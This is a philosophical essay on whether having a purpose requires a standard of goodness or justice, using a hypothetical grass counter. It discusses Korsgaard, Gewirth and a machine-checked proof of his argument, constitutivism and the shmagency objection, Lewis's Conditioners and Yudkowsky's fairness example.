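Some readers of Wittgenstein, including Saul Kripke, conclude that standards of correctness must be social. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that on this "community view", language has to be actually social, not just potentially so. Every reading of these passages is controversial. The entry also notes that Wittgenstein's target is a language that nobody else *could* understand, not a personal code that other people could in principle decipher. Anyone can understand the goal of counting grass, so even if Wittgenstein's argument applied to goals, it wouldn't rule out this one just because nobody but the grass counter had ever had it.

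If he belonged to a society of grass counters, its members might agree that a lawn is worth counting only if nobody has mown it for a month. He could then be mistaken about which lawns to count. But a practice can't supply the standard for every goal, because somebody has to start it. The first person to count a lawn presumably had a purpose before anyone joined him. The society could also be wrong about which lawns are worth counting. If its approval settled this, whatever seemed right to its members would be right, and together they would be in the same position as the diarist.

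This worry leads naturally to a standard that doesn't depend on anyone, such as the Form of the Good, which Plato describes in the *Republic* as making other things beneficial. Of the four standards, only this one is clearly independent of all agents, as the strongest versions of step 5 require. Aristotle doubts that it would be much use, and asks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* how knowing the Good itself would make a weaver or a carpenter better at his craft. A grass counter who had seen the Form might also struggle to apply it to lawns.

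### Carrots, tortoises and plain good

Korsgaard has a more basic objection to the idea of goodness that has no relation to anyone. *On Having a Good* (2014) presents her view that the concept of being good *for* someone is prior to the concept of good that applies to final ends. It follows that everything good is good for someone. *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (Korsgaard 2025) defends this view against G. E. Moore, who thought that calling something good for a person could mean only that the thing is good and the person has it, or that the person's having it is a good state of affairs.

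Korsgaard argues that carrots are good for rabbits because they meet a rabbit's needs. If they were good for rabbits simply because a carrot is a good thing to have, it would also be good for a cat to have one. Friendship is good for people because of something in their nature, and it isn't good for a solitary animal such as a tortoise. She admits in a note that a captive tortoise called Mzee was close to an orphaned hippopotamus, so an individual may be a poor guide to its kind. As for Moore's other suggestion, the obvious reason it is a good state of affairs for someone to have friends is that friends are good for her.

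Moore could say that the rabbit's health is good in itself and that carrots are only a means to it. He could also say that the valuable thing is friendship between creatures capable of it. But he would then have to explain why what is valuable depends so closely on the creatures' natures, and this is easier to explain if it is valuable *for* them.

Korsgaard reserves the concept of plain good for a different purpose, which is deciding which ends to promote. People call an end good in this sense when they decide that it is worth realising, at least by acceptable means. A steady aim is good for a would-be assassin, but nobody has to help him acquire one. In a passage that *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021) quotes, she explains that what is good absolutely is good from everyone's point of view and has no "free-floating goodness".

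If she is right, a standard of goodness must be related to some creature. It can still be independent of what the creature thinks, as a carrot is good for a rabbit even if the rabbit refuses to eat it. Someone who accepts step 4 can therefore test the grass counter's goal by what is really good for him, without accepting that the standard is entirely independent of him.

Korsgaard acknowledges an awkward consequence of her view. She describes two worlds with entirely different populations, one democratic with enough resources for everyone, the other crowded and polluted. Neither is better *for* anyone than the other, so she seems to have no grounds for calling the first better. Many people will think it plainly is better, and that some value must therefore be impersonal. Even if they are right, it follows only that comparisons between worlds need an impersonal standard, and the grass counter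 can have a goal without comparing worlds.

### Whether purposes need justice

Step 5 mentions justice as well as goodness, and Plato gives a reason to treat them differently. In the *Republic* (505d–e), Socrates says that many people would settle for what seems just, even if it isn't, but that nobody is satisfied with what only seems good. For example, a shopkeeper may be content if his customers wrongly believe that his scales are accurate, but he won't be content with medicine that only seems to cure him.

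The difference arises because the appearance of justice brings many of the things people want from justice, such as trust and freedom from punishment. The appearance of good is no such substitute for the good itself. This holds even in apparent exceptions. A novelist who would rather not find out that her book is bad presumably thinks it better to be comforted than to know, and she wants real comfort.

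Plato's remark gives some support to the correctness reading, because it suggests that people distinguish between what seems worth pursuing and what is. The support doesn't extend to justice. Someone who accepted Plato's argument that being just benefits the just person would want real justice too, but she would want it because it was good.

An earlier passage comes closer to showing that purposes need justice. In Book I, Socrates argues that a gang of thieves could achieve nothing together if its members constantly wronged one another, and that injustice within a single person would set him against himself and make him unable to act. The claim about the gang is plausible, but the thieves need to be just only to one another, and their goal is still robbery. Within one person, "justice" seems to mean that his motives cooperate. The grass counter has only one motive, so there is nothing for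 it to conflict with. At most, the argument shows what condition an agent must be in to get things done, although philosophers who derive standards from agency itself draw stronger conclusions from it.

Rawls's theory suggests that justice depends on purposes, and not the reverse. His principles of justice distribute the benefits and burdens of cooperation, so they apply to people who already want things. Korsgaard explains that Rawls's account of the good as a rational plan is his "thin" theory, and that his "full" theory adds that a person must be able to pursue her good without violating justice. An unjust plan fails this added requirement, but it is still a plan. The grass counter could go on counting even if he were the last creature alive, with nobody left to treat fairly or unfairly.

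### What the standard answers to

If a goal needs a standard, the standard may need one too. Suppose counting grass meets the standard because it suits the man's nature. He can ask why he should do what suits his nature, and he can question any further standard given in answer. In *Consciousness as a Distributed Ponzi Scheme*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Abram Demski says that justifications must go round in a circle, stop at something unexplained or continue for ever. If they can stop at an unexplained standard, a Humean will ask why they can't stop a step earlier, at the goal.

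A defender of the demand for a standard can answer the regress by saying that only goals need one. According to steps 1 and 2, an agent treats an *outcome* as worth bringing about, and it doesn't follow that he must also evaluate the standard he uses. Wittgenstein similarly wrote that we can't say of the standard metre in Paris either that it is a metre long or that it isn't, because of its special role in measuring. But Humeans can use the same comparison. The grass counter measures his actions by his final goal, and perhaps it makes no sense to measure that goal in turn. So the regress doesn't refute the demand for a standard. It does weaken the thought that a goal is baseless unless something else supports it, since whatever supports it may itself be unsupported.

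Aristotle considers a different regress in *Nicomachean Ethics* I.2. He argues that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on without limit and our desire would be empty and vain, so we must want something for its own sake. This doesn't show that everyone's desires end in the same thing, since the grass counter's end in counting. Aristotle also thinks that final ends are open to criticism. In his view, people agree that the highest good is happiness but disagree about what happiness is, and some of them are wrong.

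Two distinctions help explain how an end can be final and still open to question. As Langton (2007) recounts, Korsgaard distinguishes ends from means, and separately distinguishes things that have value in themselves from things that get it from something else. According to the abstract of Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), people often conflate the two distinctions, although some things might be good as ends *because* people take an interest in them. "What is counting for?" and "What makes counting worthwhile?" are therefore different questions. If counting is the man's final goal, the first has no further answer, but the second might.

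Harry Frankfurt answers the second question by arguing that caring about things makes them worth pursuing. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he writes that his children are valuable to him because he loves them, and that his love didn't come from noticing their value. He also argues that people can't decide what to care about unless they already care about something, since otherwise they would have no way to evaluate the possibilities. On his view, the regress ends with facts about what a person cares about.

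Step 3 doesn't necessarily rule this out, because Frankfurt leaves room for mistakes, so a goal doesn't pass as soon as someone cares about it. *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) discusses a person who cares about not stepping on cracks in the pavement. By caring, he has made the cracks important to himself. Frankfurt thinks his error is that it wasn't important to him to make them so. The standard still comes from the person, but not from his concern with cracks alone. Frankfurt also argued elsewhere that people need final ends to have something worthwhile to do, and counting grass meets that need rather well because the grass keeps growing and there is always more to count.

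Thomas Nagel agrees that ordinary justifications come to an end. In *The Absurd* (1971), he writes that nobody needs a further justification for taking aspirin for a headache. But people can also step back and see that their whole way of judging what matters rests on responses they have never justified, and they still go on taking their lives seriously. Nagel thinks this combination makes human life absurd. On his account, a standard beyond the agent would not end this kind of doubt, because people can also step back from a larger purpose, such as serving God or the progress of history.

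Nagel thinks that people who have stepped back from their lives can return to them with a sense of irony. The grass counter might decide that nothing ultimately justifies counting, and keep counting anyway. He would still have a purpose, so an agent can have one without believing that his goal meets an ultimate standard. This doesn't refute step 1, because counting may *seem* worthwhile to him again once he resumes it. Nagel finds the situation absurd only because people continue to take their aims seriously.

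### Can a final goal be unjustified?

A commenter on Demski's post thinks the question makes no sense. The commenter writes that a chain of instrumental goals ends in a terminal goal, which is the forum's name for a final goal. On this view, calling a terminal goal "unjustified" or "useless" is a category error, because an instrumental goal is unjustified if it doesn't promote a higher goal, but a terminal goal isn't supposed to promote one. When Demski asks for clarification, the commenter compares a terminal goal to a king. Following the king's orders is something subjects do, so it would be odd to say that the king doesn't follow them.

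The commenter is right about "useless", which applies to means. But the argument covers "unjustified" only if a goal must promote a further goal to be justified, which Aristotle and Korsgaard deny. A king who can't disobey his own orders can still rule badly. To show that the grass counter's final goal is exempt from every kind of criticism, the commenter would need to defend the Humean view.

Demski replies that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is "tenable but unnecessary". He had argued in the post that some circles are harmless. For example, it is rational to value money because other people expect it to be valuable, even if its value has no root source. Goals could also be circular. A man might count grass to stay calm and try to stay calm to count better. But if he wanted neither for its own sake, it is hard to see why he would bother with either. Money is less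 worrying because people can spend it on bread, which they want for other reasons.

The distinction may still be less sharp than the category argument requires. The commenter also suggests that animals don't exactly have terminal and instrumental goals, only behaviour that approximates this structure. What approximates a terminal goal one year might approximate an instrumental goal later. The change could also go the other way, since a man who began counting grass to help him sleep might keep counting after his insomnia was cured. In between, there may be no definite answer to whether counting is his final goal, and so none to whether it is a category error to ask what justifies it.

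An older post, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, runs into another problem with the definition. It describes terminal values as desirable regardless of other consequences and gives saving a sister's life as an example, but makes an exception if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The obvious solution is that her life is still valuable for its own sake but other values outweigh it. Someone with only one final goal can't use this solution.

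*Rock bottom terminal value* (2026), another LessWrong post, proposes that everyone has just one terminal value, which is happiness or flourishing. On this view, a mother who dies to save her son chooses the more flourishing outcome, even though she won't be there to experience it. It claims that even a sociopath's values fit the pattern, because the agent judges which outcome is more flourishing. This makes the proposal very hard to refute, for the same reason as Hobbes's definition of good. If flourishing is whatever outcome an agent judges better, the grass counter flourishes by counting, but this doesn't help us decide whether he should count grass.

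In a later comment, the author suggests that the rock-bottom value is *valuing* itself. Someone dying of thirst might trade many things she values for water, but might not want the water if she had to stop valuing things altogether. This resembles Frankfurt's point that people need final ends. But valuing can't be used to test one goal against another, because a person who counts grass and a person who cures diseases both value something. The author also asks in the post whether an AI that lost its terminal values would stop having instrumental goals. It would if goals can't support one another in a circle, because the means would have nothing left to serve. But to keep its instrumental goals, the AI would only need to want something for its own sake, whether or not that thing was worth wanting.

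## Standards that come from agency itself

Frankfurt ends the regress of standards with what a particular person cares about, and the Form of the Good would end it with something that depends on nobody. *Constitutivists* take a position between these two. They hold that goals answer to a standard that applies to anyone who acts, just because they are an agent. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that this view depends on claiming both that norms of rationality and morality follow from the features that make someone an agent and that we can't help being agents.

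### What chess requires of a player

Constitutivists often compare agency to chess. A woman who keeps moving her knight along the diagonals has stopped playing chess, even if she likes diagonals, because the rules are part of what playing is. The aim of the game binds players too. A player who sets out to capture a bishop and loses her queen as a result has reached her goal, but it was a poor goal for someone trying to win. According to constitutivists, the grass counter's goal could be poor in a similar way, because he has a further aim just by acting.

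The aim of chess is a better model for the standards of agency than its rules are, because a player who pursues the aim badly is still playing, whereas one who ignores the rules is not. If anyone who broke the standards of agency stopped being an agent, no agent could have a bad goal, but step 2 requires a standard that a goal could fail. Ferrero mentions the worry that constitutivism allows only perfect agents. To avoid this, constitutivists need a standard that every agent tries to meet and that some agents meet badly.

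### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made the most direct attempt to get from purposes to something like justice. He published his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* presents it, each agent must accept the following claims in turn:

- **G1.** I am acting for a purpose.
- **G2.** My purpose is good.
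- **G3.** My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, since I need them to achieve any purpose.
- **G4.** I must have freedom and well-being.
- **G5.** I have rights to freedom and well-being.
- **G6.** All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in G2 means only that the purpose is worth achieving by some criterion, so a burglar can regard a burglary as good. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own informed and unforced choice. Well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health and food. The second is whatever keeps a person's abilities from shrinking, such as not being robbed or lied to. The highest includes things that extend those abilities, such as education and self-esteem.

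In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth argues for G5 by supposing that an agent rejects it. If the agent denies that he has rights to freedom and well-being, he must also deny that other people ought to leave his freedom and well-being alone. He must then accept that they may interfere, and so that he may be left without freedom and well-being. This contradicts G4, which he has already accepted.

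At this stage the rights are *prudential*, because the agent bases his claim to them on his own needs. They become moral at G6, because his only ground for claiming them was that he is an agent with purposes, and every other agent has the same ground. Gewirth concludes that people ought to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. He calls this the Principle of Generic Consistency.

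The argument is about what agents must accept rather than what rights exist. In a summary that Toddington quotes, Gewirth says that agents make the early judgments implicitly, so a burglar need never have thought about them. If the argument works, the burglar's goal fails a standard that having any goal at all commits him to. This would support the correctness reading and make the standard a kind of justice. But the standard would only rule goals out. The Principle of Generic Consistency permits spending a free afternoon counting grass or doing almost anything else.

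### Whether the agent must value his purpose

Gewirth's reason for G2 is that nobody would choose to start acting unless he regarded his goal as worth pursuing. Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Moral Justification*, denies that being motivated to pursue a goal shows that a person regards it as worth pursuing. People can have contempt for their goals, and for themselves for pursuing them. They can also be neutral, and find it interesting that they have a certain goal without finding the goal itself interesting. She adds that goals can come from resolutions, choices, inferences, events or other people, as well as from desires.

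Suppose the grass counter resolved ten years ago to count every lawn in the city. He no longer remembers what attracted him to the idea and sees no value in it now, but he still goes out each morning because he resolved to. Like Wallace's book-burner, he seems to have a purpose that he doesn't judge to be good. Someone who believes that desires are appearances of the good could say that counting still *seems* good to him. But Gewirth needs the counter to judge that it is good, because Gewirth's argument derives other judgments from that one.

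Gewirth could reply that his argument needs only a very weak sense of "good", and that the man shows he regards counting as worth achieving in that sense by going out to count. This makes G2 hard to deny. But if regarding a purpose as good is just being set on achieving it, G4 means only that the man is set on having whatever he needs to count. It is difficult to derive a right from this, since people can be set on having things that nobody owes them.

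### Which freedoms he needs

Beyleveld, Gewirth's best-known defender, bases the argument on a version of the instrumental principle. If something is necessary for Agnes's chosen purpose, she ought to pursue or defend it, or give up the purpose. Like the wide version of the principle, this normally lets her choose another purpose instead. But if freedom and well-being are necessary for *every* purpose, Agnes can avoid having to defend them only by having no purposes at all.

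Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, doubts that agents must value anything so general. He imagines Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing the rituals Baal commanded. Zeke apparently has to value the freedom to worship Baal, but he has no reason to value the freedom to worship Marduk. Perhaps he needn't even value the freedom to choose Baal. If Baal cares only that certain human bodies make certain movements, Zeke would be content for the high priests to move his body through electrodes in his brain. He might prefer it, because people who choose freely are sometimes weak-willed.

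Regan also argues that Zeke needn't value his own life. Some projects, such as giving one's children a good start, are reasons to stay alive. Others matter to people only as long as they happen to be alive. If Baal commands people to worship him while they live, but not to prolong their lives to worship him longer, Zeke can be entirely devoted to Baal and indifferent to how long he lives.

Gewirth's defenders answer that freedom is a general capacity, so Zeke uses the same freedom to worship Baal that he would use to worship Marduk. Regan rejects this answer, though he finds it somewhat plausible for the psychological capacity to choose. He finds it implausible for freedom from interference by other people. If a town council let residents paint their houses blue but not orange, someone who wanted a blue house would have all the freedom she needed. The grass counter needs access to lawns,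 but he could achieve his purpose in a city that banned books, music and elections.

Zeke and the grass counter are unusual in having only one purpose, but Regan insists his objection doesn't depend on this. A woman with fifty purposes needs more freedoms than Zeke, but she still needs only the ones that serve those fifty. She might want extra freedoms in case she takes up a new interest next year. That is sensible, but it depends on her expecting to change and caring about the person she will become. Gewirth has to show that she must value the extra freedoms merely because she acts for a purpose.

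### Whether anyone owes him those freedoms

The legal philosopher Martin Golding objected that even if an agent must regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods, the agent needn't claim a right to them. An *amoralist*, who doesn't use the concepts of rights and obligations at all, neither asserts nor denies that other people ought to leave him alone. Gewirth's contradiction arises only for someone who says that others may interfere.

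Gewirth answers that even an amoralist has to use "ought". If something threatens his life and he can save himself only by doing X, he will accept that he ought to do X. So he must accept that he ought to be free to do it, and therefore that other people ought not to stop him. Gewirth concludes that the amoralist thinks other people owe it to him not to interfere.

The problem is the step from what the agent ought to do to what other people ought to do. A chess player who wants to win ought to protect her king, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to stop attacking it. Gewirth could answer that she can do without winning, whereas nobody can act without being alive. But two gladiators fighting to the death both need to stay alive, and each can conclude that he ought to block the next blow without thinking that the other ought not to strike it. Needing something may make an agent more determined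 to have it without entitling him to it.

Golding suggests that rights depend on mutual agreements. Gewirth replies that slaves claim rights against masters who have agreed to nothing. This is a good answer to Golding, but it doesn't show that there are prudential rights, because a slave who claims a right to freedom normally means that slavery is unjust, not just that it frustrates his purposes.

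The gladiators also raise a difficulty for G6. If one claims a right to life because he needs to live, he must admit that the other can claim the same right for the same reason. He can admit this and keep fighting, just as a chess player can recognise that her opponent has equally good reason to try to win. He would have to hold back only if his opponent's needs gave *him* a reason to, and a right based purely on his own needs doesn't imply that they do.

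### What the computer checked

In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) checked a version of Gewirth's argument with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that verifies every inference in a formal proof. They wanted to show that a computer can handle a complicated ethical theory, and they chose this one partly because András Kornai had proposed Gewirth's principle as a way to make advanced AI respect human rights.

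Their proof combines two logics. One is a *dyadic deontic logic*, in which O(φ | σ) means that φ ought to be the case given σ. The other is David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use this kind of validity to express Gewirth's idea that every agent must accept certain claims from their own standpoint.

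The main axioms, slightly simplified, are these:

- **Purpose and goodness:** if an agent acts on a purpose, the purpose is good for that agent. In symbols, ActsOnPurpose(a, P) → Good(a, P).
- **Goodness of means:** if a purpose is good for an agent who needs something to achieve it, having that thing is good for the agent too.
- **Goodness and obligation:** anything possible ought to be the case, given that it is necessarily good for an agent. In symbols, O(φ | □Good(a, φ)).
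- **Freedom and well-being:** every agent needs them for every purpose, and it is possible to have them and possible to lack them.
- **"Ought" implies "ought to can":** if something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
- **Interference:** someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not actually possible.

In the formalization, a right to something is an obligation that nobody interfere with one's having it. The proof assistant Isabelle verified that, given these axioms and definitions, every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. Another program, Nitpick, found a situation in which all the axioms are true, so the proof doesn't depend on a contradiction among them.

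Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that they had to supply three premises that Gewirth left unstated: the link between goodness and obligation, the account of interference, and the principle that "ought" implies "ought to can", which replaces the more familiar "ought implies can". Gewirth comes close to stating the last, but the formal proof requires all three to be explicit.

Most of the disputed steps are axioms of the proof, so the proof does not establish them. Piper denies G2, the axiom linking acting on a purpose to holding it good. Regan attacks the claim that agents need freedom and well-being for every purpose. The proof's validity shows only that anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise, as Piper and Regan already do.

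The axiom about obligation is the most revealing, because its "ought" doesn't belong to anyone in particular. If a gladiator's survival is necessarily good for him, the axiom implies that it ought to happen, and not just that *he* ought to try to bring it about. The axiom also applies to every agent, so if he accepts it, he must also accept that his opponent's survival ought to happen. Ordinary logic is then enough to generalise from one agent's rights to everyone's, but an amoralist has no reason to accept the axiom.

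The account of interference also has the odd consequence that if a drought makes a farmer's well-being impossible, some individual is interfering with it. The proof uses this equivalence between impossibility and interference to get from "it ought to be possible for me to have well-being" to "nobody ought to interfere with it". Someone could accept the first claim because they think wells ought to be deeper, without having any person's interference in mind.

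### Self-constitution and making sense

Korsgaard and Velleman look for a standard in what acting is, without relying on a claim to rights. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that the function of action is to make someone a unified agent, who is the author of what she does. If a woman's hand jerks when a doctor taps her elbow, the movement comes only from some force within her. For a movement to be her action, it has to come from her as a whole.

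Korsgaard compares acting with building a house. Houses provide shelter, so a house whose roof leaks is bad by the same standard that makes it a house. Similarly, a bad action does a poor job of unifying the agent. Here Korsgaard develops Plato's remark that injustice within a person would leave him unable to act. Berdini finds the crucial step towards norms in Korsgaard's view that constitutive norms both define a thing and set the standard for judging it.

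She also argues that agents must follow principles that extend beyond the present case. If a man acts on whatever impulse he has, without committing himself to anything about similar occasions, there is no difference between him and the impulse. To act *on* an impulse, he has to regard it as a reason, and a reason would also apply in relevantly similar circumstances. Korsgaard thinks this leads eventually to Kant's moral law. The grass counter could easily follow a principle that extends beyond the present case, by counting today for a reason he would also accept tomorrow. Showing that he must treat other people's reasons as having a claim on him takes much more argument.

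Velleman used to describe the constitutive aim of action as conscious control of one's behaviour, but later emphasised making sense to oneself. In his example, someone walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly can't remember why. The walker knows where he is and can see that he is walking, but he stops until he remembers what he is doing. Velleman thinks people who act are always trying to do what they can understand themselves as doing, though they seldom think about it. On his view, a consideration is a reason for an action if it would help the action make sense in light of the agent's desires, character and circumstances.

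On this view, a grass counter who suddenly found himself smashing car windows would have trouble making sense of it, but a confirmed vandal would not. Both aim to make sense of themselves, but what achieves that aim depends on what each is like. The aim therefore provides a test that some goals fail, although a vandal who understands himself perfectly well may pass. Clark describes Velleman's strategy as explaining how practical reason can be objective, and then how it supports morality. The vandal's case suggests that the second step requires much more than this test. Velleman can point out that people make sense of themselves more easily when those around them also find them intelligible, which may favour cooperation. But this is only a tendency, and a gang of vandals might understand one another very well.

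### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that none of these standards has authority unless people have a reason to be agents. He imagines a *shmagent*, who is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim supposed to be constitutive of agency. If Korsgaard tells him that he can't act without trying to constitute himself, he can reply that he is "perfectly happy" performing shmactions instead of actions. Similarly, a chess player who loses interest in winning can ask why she should play chess, and the rules of chess don't give her a reason to.

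Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the "largest jurisdiction", since anyone who plays chess, or decides to stop, is also acting. It is also *closed* under reflection. People can stop playing chess and consider whether to go on, but considering whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency. Even someone deciding whether to end her life is looking for a good enough reason, so she is trying to meet agency's standards. There could be beings that are wholly indifferent to those standards, but they wouldn't be asking for a reason, so if one of them produced the words of Enoch's shmagent, it would not be raising a challenge.

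Enoch suggested that even if agency is inescapable, someone could take part in it half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero thinks this is possible in chess because a person can go through the motions for some other purpose, such as pleasing a child. But someone who has a further purpose in going through the motions of acting really is acting.

Enoch (2011) replies in *Shmagency revisited* that it doesn't matter whether anyone could consistently be a shmagent. He treats the sceptic as a way of presenting a problem that agents have with their own commitments. Suppose a philosopher writes a paper arguing that writing papers is intellectually corrupting. She may be inconsistent, but if her argument is good, everyone else who writes papers still has a problem. Enoch also describes himself as a grudging patriot, who can't help being moved by his country's flag and sports teams even though he thinks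 he shouldn't be. Likewise, we might all have an aim that we can't get rid of and still have no reason to endorse it.

Enoch is right that silencing the shmagent doesn't justify agency. Ferrero had already allowed that agents might find their own standards inconsistent on examination, and that agency might not be able to validate itself. But the shmagent has given no reason to stop being an agent, unlike the philosopher who attacks papers, who has given a reason to stop writing them. The patriot also criticises his feelings by standards he accepts, such as fairness to other countries. If he tried to criticise *all* his standards at once, it isn't clear what standard he would use. So Ferrero's reply defends constitutivism against the charge that it could never get started, but doesn't show that any particular version succeeds.

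Other constitutivists think both sides have given the question too much importance. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons for acting even if there were no reason to be an agent. This seems right, because a man who had no reason to become a father can still have reasons to feed his children. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also holds that philosophers have overestimated the objection, and that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

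*Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy* (2019) accepts that the reply from inescapability works against some versions of the objection, but argues that the reply leaves people alienated from moral norms. The grass counter might accept that he must keep his promises because otherwise he wouldn't be a fully unified agent, and still not see what this has to do with his promise to his daughter or with counting grass. Even if he can't escape the standard, it might seem no more his own than the flag seems to the grudging patriot.

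### Agents, shmagents and purposes

Enoch asks whether the standards of agency have authority, but an argument about purposes has to settle whether anyone can have a purpose without them. Suppose a shmagent counts blades of grass. He carries a notebook, starts again when he loses his place and goes home when it gets dark. He has no interest in unifying himself or in understanding what he does. It is natural to say that he counts in order to get a number, and by the argument's original definition, that is enough for him to have a purpose.

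Ferrero doubts that such a being could resemble an agent for long, because if it really were indifferent to the standards of agency, any similarity would be an extraordinary coincidence. That is plausible if the standards include taking the means to one's ends, since someone who ignored that requirement while trying to count things would soon fail to count anything. It is less plausible for self-understanding, and less plausible still for respecting other people's rights, since many people count, steal and build houses with little self-understanding or respect for rights.

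Ferrero's argument also concerns what he calls full-fledged intentional agency, which includes the ability to ask for and give reasons. A dog that opens a cupboard to get chocolate can't do this. So even if nobody who asks the question can escape the standards of this kind of agency, it doesn't follow that everything with a purpose is subject to them.

Constitutivists could choose a more modest account of agency that includes the dog, but the standards drawn from it would be more modest too. Ferrero notes that some critics think the features of agency are already too thin a basis for substantive norms. An aim that every purposive creature has, such as getting what it is after, hardly differs from the success standard. A richer aim, such as being the unified author of one's actions, might show that some goals are bad, but some creatures may have goals without having that aim.

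### How far the standard lies beyond the agent

If constitutivists can find a rich enough aim that every agent has, it would set a standard independent of each agent's particular goals. The grass counter couldn't make his goal meet that standard just by adopting the goal, any more than a chess player can make a move good by deciding on it. He also couldn't get rid of the standard by changing his other values. Constitutivists can therefore accept step 4.

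The theories differ in how much their verdict depends on the grass counter himself. The aim Velleman describes is common to all agents, but whether counting grass achieves it depends on the man's desires and self-understanding. Korsgaard's requirement that reasons apply to similar cases depends less on him, because the same principle would pass or fail whoever adopted it. Gewirth's standard goes furthest beyond the individual, since it requires the grass counter to take account of everyone his counting affects. If he keeps a groundsman from working, for example, his devotion to counting does not excuse him.

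But the strongest versions of step 5 require a standard that is entirely independent of agents, and none of these is. Gewirth derives his principle from what agents must claim for themselves, so in a world without agents it would have nobody to bind or protect. Korsgaard's and Velleman's standards would have nothing to apply to in that world either. The standards of chess are similar. A player can't turn a losing position into a winning one by preferring it, but without the game there would be no winning or losing. People invented chess and could change its rules, but nobody invented agency, so its standards are harder to escape. They still have no source outside agents.

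## Agents that pursue goals without using the concepts of good or justice

Constitutivists look for a standard that applies to anyone who has a goal. Other writers have imagined agents that reject the concepts of good and justice, or that never use them. If such agents could have purposes, that would count against the concept reading, and perhaps against other versions of the argument.

### Lewis's Conditioners

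In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis imagines people who have rejected all inherited value. Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the *Tao* and thought cultures everywhere had recognised. In his scenario, one generation learns to control human nature so completely that a few of its members, the Conditioners, can decide what everyone after them will value. Earlier teachers passed on values that they thought applied to themselves as well as their pupils, but the Conditioners regard conscience as something they can manufacture.

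Lewis allows that the Conditioners may at first feel a duty to do humanity good. But they also have to decide whether people should go on having a sense of duty. In a passage quoted by Joe Carlsmith, who discusses the book in an essay on shaping the values of the future, Lewis writes that duty is on trial and "cannot also be the judge." His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Conditioners have to decide which values people will have.
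2. No value can help them decide whether people should have that same value.
3. Every value is one they have to decide about.
4. So no value can guide their decisions.
5. So they can act only on impulses that never claimed to be justified, such as a desire for their own pleasure.

Carlsmith rejects the second premise. Suppose the Conditioners could make everyone stop loving joy and start loving rocks and cruelty. They could refuse because this would lead to a world of rocks and cruelty, which they don't want. They would be using their love of joy to decide whether to keep that love, but Carlsmith sees no confusion in this unless they imagine that the judgment comes from the Tao.

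People can reject a value even when they judge it by that same value, though Lewis might object that the outcome is fixed in advance. For example, a Conditioner with a strong sense of duty might decide that it is his duty not to instil that sense in future children, to spare them the guilt he has suffered. The fourth step also doesn't follow from the first three, because even if no value could be used to judge itself, the Conditioners could use compassion to decide about duty and duty to decide about compassion.

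Even if Lewis is right that the Conditioners have only impulses left, he still expects them to reshape humanity for their own pleasure, which would take a lot of planning. A Conditioner who spends thirty years producing a docile generation to build him palaces seems to have a purpose, unlike a marble in a bowl. To use Lewis's argument in support of step 4, someone would have to show that nobody can act on an impulse for a purpose, and Lewis doesn't try to. He concludes that all rule is tyranny without a belief in objective value, which is a claim about power and allows that tyrants have purposes.

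Carlsmith accepts that if there is a Tao, people who ignore it could do terrible things with the future. This doesn't support step 4 either, because the Conditioners must have goals for those goals to be terrible.

Lewis thinks the people whom the Conditioners produce would be weak, however powerful their machines, because others would have decided in advance how those people would use the machines. Carlsmith imagines that he can create either Alice, who loves paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Whoever he creates will receive a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. He creates Bob, knowing that Bob will choose joy. Carlsmith argues that Bob is as free as anyone else, because everyone's values have causes, and Bob is no less free because another person planned his. Even if Carlsmith is wrong about freedom, Bob's purpose is his own in the sense that matters here, because he makes joy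 out of his own love for it. A machine could therefore have a goal of its own even if its designers chose that goal.

### Three people and a pie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, agrees with Lewis that a standard such as justice doesn't depend on what anyone happens to want, but he doesn't think such a standard needs a Tao. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), he imagines that Zaire, Yancy and Xannon come across a pie at the same moment in unclaimed territory. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks it's fair for each of them to get a third. Xannon thinks that a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's ideas about what is fair.

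Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. Nobody baked the pie or got there first, so nothing distinguishes the three claims. He treats fairness as a function that takes a situation as input and outputs a division. For three finders, one pie and no other relevant facts, the output is a third each. Zaire's beliefs about fairness aren't part of the input, so he can't change the output by disagreeing.

Yudkowsky objects that if fairness were just whatever everyone thinks is fair, the definition would be circular. Some arithmetic shows when this is a problem. Let *x* be the share that Xannon thinks Zaire should get, and suppose that Xannon averages all three opinions, including Xannon's own. If we count Zaire's demand as an opinion about fairness, then:

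x = (1 + 1/3 + x) / 3, so x = 2/3

Zaire would get two thirds of the pie and the others a sixth each. This division may be unfair, but it is definite, because Zaire and Yancy have opinions that don't depend on Xannon's. If all three held Xannon's view, the equation would be x = (x + x + x) / 3, which is true for any number. Someone has to have an independent idea of fairness before anyone else can defer to it.

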